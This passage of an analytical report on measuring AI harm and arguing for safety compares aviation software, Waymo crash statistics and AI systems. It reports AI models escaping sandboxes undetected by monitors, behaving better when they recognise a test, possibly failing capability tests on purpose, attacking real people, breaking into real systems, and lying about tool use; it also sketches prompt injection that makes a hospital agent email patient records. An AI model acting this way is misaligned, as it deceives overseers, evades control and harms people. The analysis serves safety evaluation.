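|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A, AI from 2024 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 |
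| School B, AI from 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

From 2023 to 2025, A falls four points behind B, which is the correct effect of AI on A. From 2025 to 2026, both schools lose two points. Because A was still getting worse, anyone who used it as the comparison for B would wrongly conclude that AI did B no harm. The comparison should include only schools that don't have AI yet.

Companies choose when to adopt AI, which also makes its effect on jobs harder to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that growing companies may adopt it earlier, that employers may stop hiring before they start using it, and that one company's adoption can affect workers at another. The French finding on total staff has these weaknesses too.

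Repeated surveys, in which researchers ask a new random sample of people the same questions every year, suit harms that exist only across a population. To measure whether writing is becoming more uniform, researchers could have 1,000 people write a page on the same topic each year and calculate the average similarity of all 499,500 pairs of pages. A rise would show that writing had become more uniform but not that AI was the cause, since shared television programmes and social media could have the same effect.

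A trial of such harms has to randomise whole schools or towns. If only half the people in a town used a chatbot, the other half would still hear the users' opinions and compete with them for jobs. But a trial with 20 towns has only 20 units to compare, however many people live in them.

### When everyone already uses AI

People without AI are becoming hard to find. In a survey from early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of French companies with at least 20 employees used generative AI, as did more than 80% of those with 500 or more. Some were only experimenting, but few large companies could serve as a comparison group without AI.

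Effects are much harder to detect when people in the control group use AI anyway. In the depression example, suppose two thirds of the people told to avoid the chatbot still use it. The difference between the groups shrinks from 0.1 percentage points to 0.033, so the trial needs about 1.5 million people in each group instead of 163,000.

Researchers can compare heavy users with light ones instead, but this works only if heavier use does more harm. If everyone's writing has become equally uniform, or if a little use does all the damage, they will find no difference. They could also pay a random half of volunteers to give up chatbots for six months. That would measure the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting, because a lost skill can take longer than six months to return.

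Measurements from before AI arrived become more valuable as fewer people remain unexposed to it, and nobody can go back and collect them. Schools that kept their old exam papers can give them to today's students under the same conditions. But the pandemic also disrupted those students' education, so lower marks alone wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

When everyone has access to an AI system, researchers can sometimes still compare how the same people do on different tasks. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of an online maths platform whose students could all use ChatGPT. Some practice problems were text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph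 problems, in supervised tests where cheating was difficult. Because the same students did both kinds, a general decline in ability can't easily explain the difference. But the method measures only the extra harm on text problems, so if ChatGPT also made students less willing to work on graph problems, the total harm is larger.

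## Arguing for safety without a harm rate

A hospital is deciding whether to let an AI agent read patient records to write discharge letters. The managers want to know how often the agent will send a record to the wrong person. It hasn't written any letters yet, so they have to decide without a rate.

Engineers had this problem with aircraft software long before it arose with AI. They wanted to know before the first flight that a failure would almost never happen, and two papers from 1993 explain why they couldn't establish this by testing.

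### A billion hours without a failure

The usual target for a passenger aircraft's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extravagant than it sounds. At that rate, a given critical system would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

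A system that just meets a target of one failure in a billion hours would take 114,155 years on average to fail for the first time, with a single computer running day and night. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it meets the target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 computers on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

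Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only about a one in a million chance of another billion.

Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the common faults appear first. In one military-style command and control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that figure in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that figure. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so strictly the count of failure-free running time restarts after every fix.

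AI developers have the advantage of being able to run a million copies of a chatbot at once, which would complete a billion hours of testing in six weeks. But the test conversations have to resemble real ones, and somebody has to recognise every failure, which is hard when failures are rare. Even deployment simulation, which replays real conversations, can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Developers also replace their models every few months, and the old model's record doesn't carry over to the new one.

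### How aircraft software gets approved

Aviation regulators approve software without requiring an estimate of its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's 1985 standard, which said that methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. The standard therefore set no numerical limit and described good practice instead. A later version, DO-178B, requires developers of the most critical software to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Showing this is extremely expensive, and there is little evidence of how much safer it makes the software.

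Other industries have made different choices. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, although it states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Britain's nuclear guidelines don't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needs a shutdown system that fails only once in a million demands, its designers have to add a separate mechanism that fails at most once in 100, and show that the two won't fail together.

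Littlewood and Strigini think following good practice provides far less assurance than is needed, though they don't deny that it can produce very reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them for years, so this evidence wasn't available to anyone approving the first one.

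The hospital can ask for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence can concern how the developer worked, what safeguards could stop a mistake from reaching a patient, or what the model cannot do.

### Did the developer work carefully?

Process assurance is evidence that the developer followed sound practice. The hospital might ask whether the developer tested the agent on two patients with the same name, paid outsiders to try to trick it into leaking a record, and repeated those tests after every update. Bad answers are very informative. For example, a developer who has never tested the agent on two patients with the same name isn't ready to sell it to a hospital.

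Good answers are weaker evidence, because they matter only if good practice reliably leads to safe systems. Suppose a developer has used the same methods for ten earlier agents, and all ten were safe. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone with no prior opinion, after n successes out of n the chance that the next agent is safe is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Here that is 11/12, which leaves a one in 12 chance that the eleventh agent isn't safe. The formula also assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it runs on a new model. And somebody must have established that the first ten were safe, which again requires measuring harm.

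Checking that a company followed its own procedures can also give small and large lapses the same weight. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that in 2024 it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could have made a dangerous model look harmless.

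### Following a record out of the building

Hazard assurance starts with the harm and works backwards. The analyst lists the ways a record could reach the wrong person, then checks what would stop each one. Here is one of them, with invented figures:

- Attackers send the hospital 100 documents a year containing hidden instructions to email them a patient's record.
- The agent obeys 5% of these instructions.
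- A filter blocks email to unapproved addresses, but lets 1% through.
- A clinician approves every email, but misses 20% of the bad ones.

The expected number of leaks is 100 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. This kind of analysis shows which barrier matters most, and the hospital can test each barrier separately with far fewer trials than it would need to observe leaks.

The calculation assumes the filter is on. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a barrier was missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents and missed a batch that contained the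 fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

If there is a 5% chance that someone has configured the hospital's filter wrongly and it blocks nothing, the expected number of leaks becomes

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.06 a year

That is one leak every 17 years instead of one every 100 years, and 84% of the risk now comes from the possibility that the filter isn't working. Checking the filter every week would reduce the hospital's risk more than training the agent to obey fewer attackers.

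Multiplying the percentages also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job, in the hope that their mistakes would differ. The programs failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A disguised document could fool both the agent and the clinician. If the hospital replaced the clinician with a second language model, the same disguise might fool both models.

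An analyst can also miss a route. The agent might paste one John Smith's test results into a letter to another John Smith, and the filter would allow it because the address is a real patient's. Simpler designs leave fewer routes to miss. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is possible only if a system has few interacting parts. The hospital could limit the agent to one record at a time and block it from sending email, since permissions are much easier to check than a model's judgement.

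### When the model isn't able to do it

Capability assurance is an argument that the model can't do the dangerous thing, whatever it or its users intend. It doesn't help with the mix-up between the John Smiths, which takes no skill. But it is difficult to copy thousands of records past the hospital's network controls unnoticed. If a model fails at this even when testers help it and tell it to try, the hospital has good evidence that the model won't do it for any reason, including reasons nobody thought of.

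The evidence is only as good as the testers' attempts to draw out the model's ability, and it does not carry over to a new model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A hospital that had relied on earlier models' inability to escape undetected would now need a better barrier.

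In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic can therefore no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks this ability, and for that threat it now relies on safeguards that block such help. It still argues that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but it holds this view "with some uncertainty".

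It can be hard to tell when the argument no longer holds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that matching the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No team scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold for new weapons, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. This is a fair request, because a company that hasn't set a cutoff in advance can always find a reason why the latest score isn't high enough.

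Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research, which a model can cross by doubling the pace of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times. The two figures may not be comparable, because Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in what AI can do, and making researchers twice as productive doesn't necessarily double that.

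### What companies put in writing

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, as GovAI notes. These frameworks describe dangerous capabilities and what the company will do as its models approach them. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes how the argument for safety should change. For sabotage by an AI, the argument may at first be simple and depend heavily on what models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably need to restrict what models can access, monitor them, and show that they aren't inclined to deceive people. Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but doesn't promise to do it alone.

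In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

Risk reports set out the whole argument for safety. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) makes eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose, which is capability assurance. Another is that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe, which is hazard assurance. The claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely is partly process assurance, because it rests partly on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained these ones. The chapter also claims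 that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, which is probably the hardest to test.

The conclusions are in words rather than numbers. A pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned AI would contribute to a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is a good sign that Anthropic did not wait for a catastrophe to raise its estimate, but readers can't tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. *AI hallucinating misleading information* splits the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors, and finds that the report rates most of them in words and one not at all.

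Outsiders have had limited power to check these arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers models that have crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision, whereas an aircraft maker has to convince a regulator.

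The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives a regulator some of that role. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter combines all three kinds of assurance. It asks makers of the most capable models to define unacceptable levels of risk in advance, largely in terms of capabilities. It also asks them to work out how each serious harm could happen, test their safeguards, say who in the company is responsible, and send the AI Office a report on each model.

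The hospital can't use any of this to decide whether to trust the agent with patient records. Anthropic's framework covers only catastrophic risks, and the EU's safety chapter covers harms on a very large scale. A leaked record falls outside both, so the hospital and the company selling the agent need a safety case of their own.

### Models that recognise a test

Most of these arguments use behavioral tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

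This could mislead the hospital. Suppose an agent leaks a record in 0.1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 1% of the others. If it classifies 96% of tests correctly, the measured leak rate will be 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1% ≈ 0.14%. If it misclassifies only 5% of its real work as tests, the leak rate in real work will be about 0.96%, seven times as high.

One reply is that suspicion needn't change behaviour. A nurse who knows an inspector is watching may wash her hands as she always does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction but finds that Anthropic's published results don't settle the question. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 during its audits and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It gave little indication of whether awareness made those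 choices better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. In the previous version, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so the exact figures don't mean much, but it is the right experiment to run. The hospital could ask for the same comparison, with and without a line telling the agent that its handling of records is being tested.

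Another reply is that bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, even though a pass is less reassuring than it used to be. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

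Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. Some barriers work whether or not the model recognises a test. For example, an agent without permission to open a record can't leak it. Capability tests offer less protection, because a model that recognises one could fail it on purpose.

### Before Waymo had a crash record

Waymo also had to decide whether to launch before it had a harm rate. When it opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, its cars had driven about 65,000 miles there with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's current benchmark for Phoenix implies that human drivers would have about 0.13 injury crashes over that distance. Cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers would have had more than a one-in-four chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

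The decision therefore rested on a safety case. Waymo had analysed what could go wrong, run simulations, staged dangerous situations on closed roads, and driven millions of miles with a trained person ready to take over. Because that person could step in, Waymo could observe mistakes before they hurt anyone.

The hospital can start in the same way. For the first few months, the agent drafts letters and a clinician reads each one before sending it. If the clinicians find no details from another patient's record in 3,000 drafts, the rule of three puts the rate of such errors below one in 1,000, as long as they would have noticed any. At 50 letters a day, checking 3,000 drafts takes two months. There could still be almost one bad draft every 20 days, so the clinicians should probably keep reading.

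## How different driving really is

Researchers estimated Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles from police records and traffic volumes, then corrected it twice. The resulting figure can make harm from driving look easier to measure than it is. If driving also needs this much estimation, general-purpose AI may not be such a special case.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

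Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the reported human rate must be about 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56. Compared with that rate, Waymo's cars have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. Waymo can't easily calculate a confidence interval for the 32%, which comes from several sources, and it acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location.

The word "crash" also means different things in the two sets of data. IIHS notes that until the federal rules changed in 2025, they counted it as a crash when a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. A human driver who did the same would be unlikely to report it to the police. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing how often cars are towed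 would also be unfair, because a minor knock can disable a driverless car's sensors when a person could have driven home.

The second correction is for location. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo employees Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's early test areas in San Francisco had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in dense areas, and the human crash rate on the streets they used was over 30% above the county's. A county average would therefore have made Waymo look worse than it was. Waymo can't make the same correction for time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages.

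If the correction for location raised the benchmark by 30% in every city, removing both corrections would lower the human rate to 2.56 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.97 and Waymo's reduction to 66%. The two corrections, which few readers see, can therefore almost double the expected number of human crashes, but Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate with or without them.

The RAVE checklist gives researchers some rules for making these choices. Scanlon and colleagues ask them to match crashes and mileage on both sides and to show how the result changes under other assumptions. If some bias remains, they ask researchers to prefer assumptions that make the driverless car look less safe. The checklist has also prompted work on an international standard.

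Publishing a benchmark early makes it harder to pick one that suits the result. Waymo's researchers published *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023) when its cars had driven less than a twentieth of their current distance, but the correction for location came later.

### Why IIHS gets 68%

Waymo scales up the human count to include unreported crashes. IIHS reduced Waymo's count to the crashes a person would probably have reported. Its researchers kept any crash in which an airbag went off, but dropped crashes in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

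That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. The rates per million miles are:

- Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 ≈ 1.28
- human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222,000 ≈ 4.06

Waymo's rate is 68% lower. This is a smaller reduction than 82%, but it includes crashes that damaged only property. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%. The two teams dealt with unreported crashes in opposite ways and got almost the same result, which is good evidence that the 82% doesn't depend on Waymo's 32% correction. The teams aren't completely independent, since the leader of the IIHS study wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo employees.

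The results for individual cities are much further apart:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin figure from IIHS means very little because it covers only about 555,000 miles. At the overall rate, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so a single crash could change the result completely.

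San Francisco is harder to explain. If IIHS used a plain average for the area, raising its human rate by 30% to allow for busier streets would turn the 35% into 50%, still far from 90%. Perhaps Waymo's cars are much better at avoiding injuries there than avoiding dents, or perhaps San Franciscans report fewer minor crashes to the police. The same cars look very different depending on which figure is quoted.

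The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* calls reading reports by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. It also relies on mileage data that the law doesn't require Waymo to publish. Lin and colleagues see the same difficulty with other AI systems, where the company with the best access to the evidence also has an interest in the result.

### Fewer deaths, but worse ones

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to relying on an average, even an accurate one. He imagines that every American car drives itself and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But everyone who dies is a child on a marked crossing near a school, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He doubts that the public would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

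In his second, less extreme example, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. There were 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so about 22,600 pedestrians would die each year. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40%, but people who couldn't afford a robotaxi would be in much more danger on foot. The invented chatbot update that helped most users but endangered vulnerable ones has the same problem.

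Koopman proposes setting several limits and requiring a car to meet each one, however well it does on the others. It should be no more dangerous than human drivers overall, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, and obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. He also wants to count failures that injure nobody, such as blocking a fire engine or driving past a stopped school bus.

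So far, Waymo's data don't show risk moving from passengers to pedestrians. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers. They also had 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers would be expected to have. But these figures don't separate children from adults, and they wouldn't include someone who died in a fire because a robotaxi had delayed the fire engine.

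Koopman would also rather measure harm per person than per mile, because cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% before crashes increased. It could have made a stronger argument, because its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so they would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

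Driving is also a less closed task than it sounds. A car may meet floodwater, armed police or a child on a sled, and nobody can list everything else that might be on a road. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow, so it doesn't show how safe its cars would be on a freeway in a blizzard.

### What driving has that a chatbot lacks

These are good reasons to treat driving figures with more care, but harm from driving is still easier to measure than harm from chatbots. The two corrections to Waymo's benchmark change the human rate by a factor of less than two, while the human rate is more than five times Waymo's. The corrections are fairly small because a crash leaves dents, police reports and insurance claims, and researchers can check one kind of record against another. Nobody knows whether half of the injuries from chatbots' advice come to light or one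 in a thousand.

Miles also work well as a unit of exposure. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues borrow three tests for such a unit from insurance: expected losses should be proportional to it, it should be easy to obtain and verify, and it helps if people have used it before. They found nearly 20 studies of driverless cars from the past decade, and all used miles. Messages to a general-purpose AI are easy to count, but expected harm isn't proportional to their number.

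Harm from driving can also depend on someone else's choices. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software has less influence over a crash that another driver causes. Almost every injury from a chatbot's advice depends on the choices of another person, who also chose what to ask.

American police also grade injuries on a common scale that runs up to "incapacitating" and "killed", so every crash can be ranked by severity. Harms from AI can be as different as a leaked diary and a deleted database, and they have no such ranking.

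### Three systems compared

A crash rate needs a defined task, a countable harmful event, a unit of exposure and people who do the same job. Three AI systems have these to very different degrees: a coding agent, a medical assistant that only chooses acne treatments (like the one in Utah's pilot) and a companion chatbot that will talk about anything.

| | Coding agent | Acne prescriber | Companion chatbot |
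|---|---|---|---|
| Defined task | Partly | Yes | No |
| Countable event | Yes for lost data, no for hidden flaws in code | Yes for wrong prescriptions, and for injuries if someone follows up the patients | Yes for deaths, no for dependence |
| Unit of exposure | Tasks with access to valuable data | Patients | Hours or users, both poor |
| People doing the same job | Engineers, but without a known error rate | Doctors | Nobody |

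When the harm is lost data, the coding agent can be measured much like a car. Its jobs vary, as car journeys do. The main thing missing is the rate at which people lose data doing the same work, and even with that rate, the comparison would cover only lost data. A security flaw in the agent's code might go unnoticed for two years, and by then several people and other agents could have edited the same file.

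The acne prescriber has all four ingredients, and in one way it is easier to test than a car. A doctor and an AI can assess the same patient, whereas a person and a driverless car can never drive the same mile in the same traffic. But to show that wrong prescriptions cause a severe reaction in fewer than one patient in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients with no such reaction, by the rule of three.

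The companion chatbot has no satisfactory unit of exposure. Suppose chatbots A and B each leave ten users in every thousand unable to cope without them. People spend 100 hours a year with A and 300 with B. Per hour, B looks three times as safe, although it harms the same share of its users and takes up more of their time. Time spent with a companion may be part of the harm, whereas a mile of driving is only an opportunity for a crash. Counting users avoids this problem, but it treats someone who tried the chatbot once the same as someone who talks to it every night.

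The companion chatbot has no obvious baseline either, since its users might otherwise have called a friend, watched television or talked to nobody. Koopman's separate limits suit it better than a single rate does, because a company can limit how often its chatbot encourages teenagers to hurt themselves without deciding how that harm compares with loneliness in adults.

The contrast with driving is therefore overstated for the acne prescriber and for data lost by coding agents, but entirely fair for the companion. Whether the contrast holds depends more on how narrowly the job is defined than on whether a language model does it.

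### When the software changes

In both fields, updating a system makes its old safety record weaker evidence of how safe it is now. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) pointed out that Google's cars had driven 1.9 million miles but the newest version had driven fewer. Koopman makes the same objection to today's figures.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. But the combined figure could easily make a bad update hard to see. Suppose the latest version has driven 20 million of the 271.3 million miles and has injury crashes at twice the old rate. It would have about 27 injury crashes instead of 13. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and the reduction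 would fall from 82% to 81%. For the new version alone, the reduction would be only 64%.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend publishing results for several periods, such as a single version, the most recent miles and the whole history. Researchers should choose the periods before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever looks best. It also isn't clear how big a change must be to count as a new version.

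AI models can change more abruptly than this. The rate at which ChatGPT lied about using tools roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But a new model also builds up a record quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo needs five weeks to drive 20 million miles, while ChatGPT receives about 100 million messages an hour.

Developers can also test a new version on old work, as OpenAI does with past conversations and coding tasks. Researchers could have an AI acne prescriber reassess earlier patients from their records, then compare its choices with the doctors'. Neither test puts anyone at risk. For common mistakes, frequent updates may therefore be less of a problem for AI than for cars.

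Model changes are a much bigger problem for slow harms. A study that followed users of a companion chatbot for two years would probably cover several models, and the company might have withdrawn all of them before the results came out.
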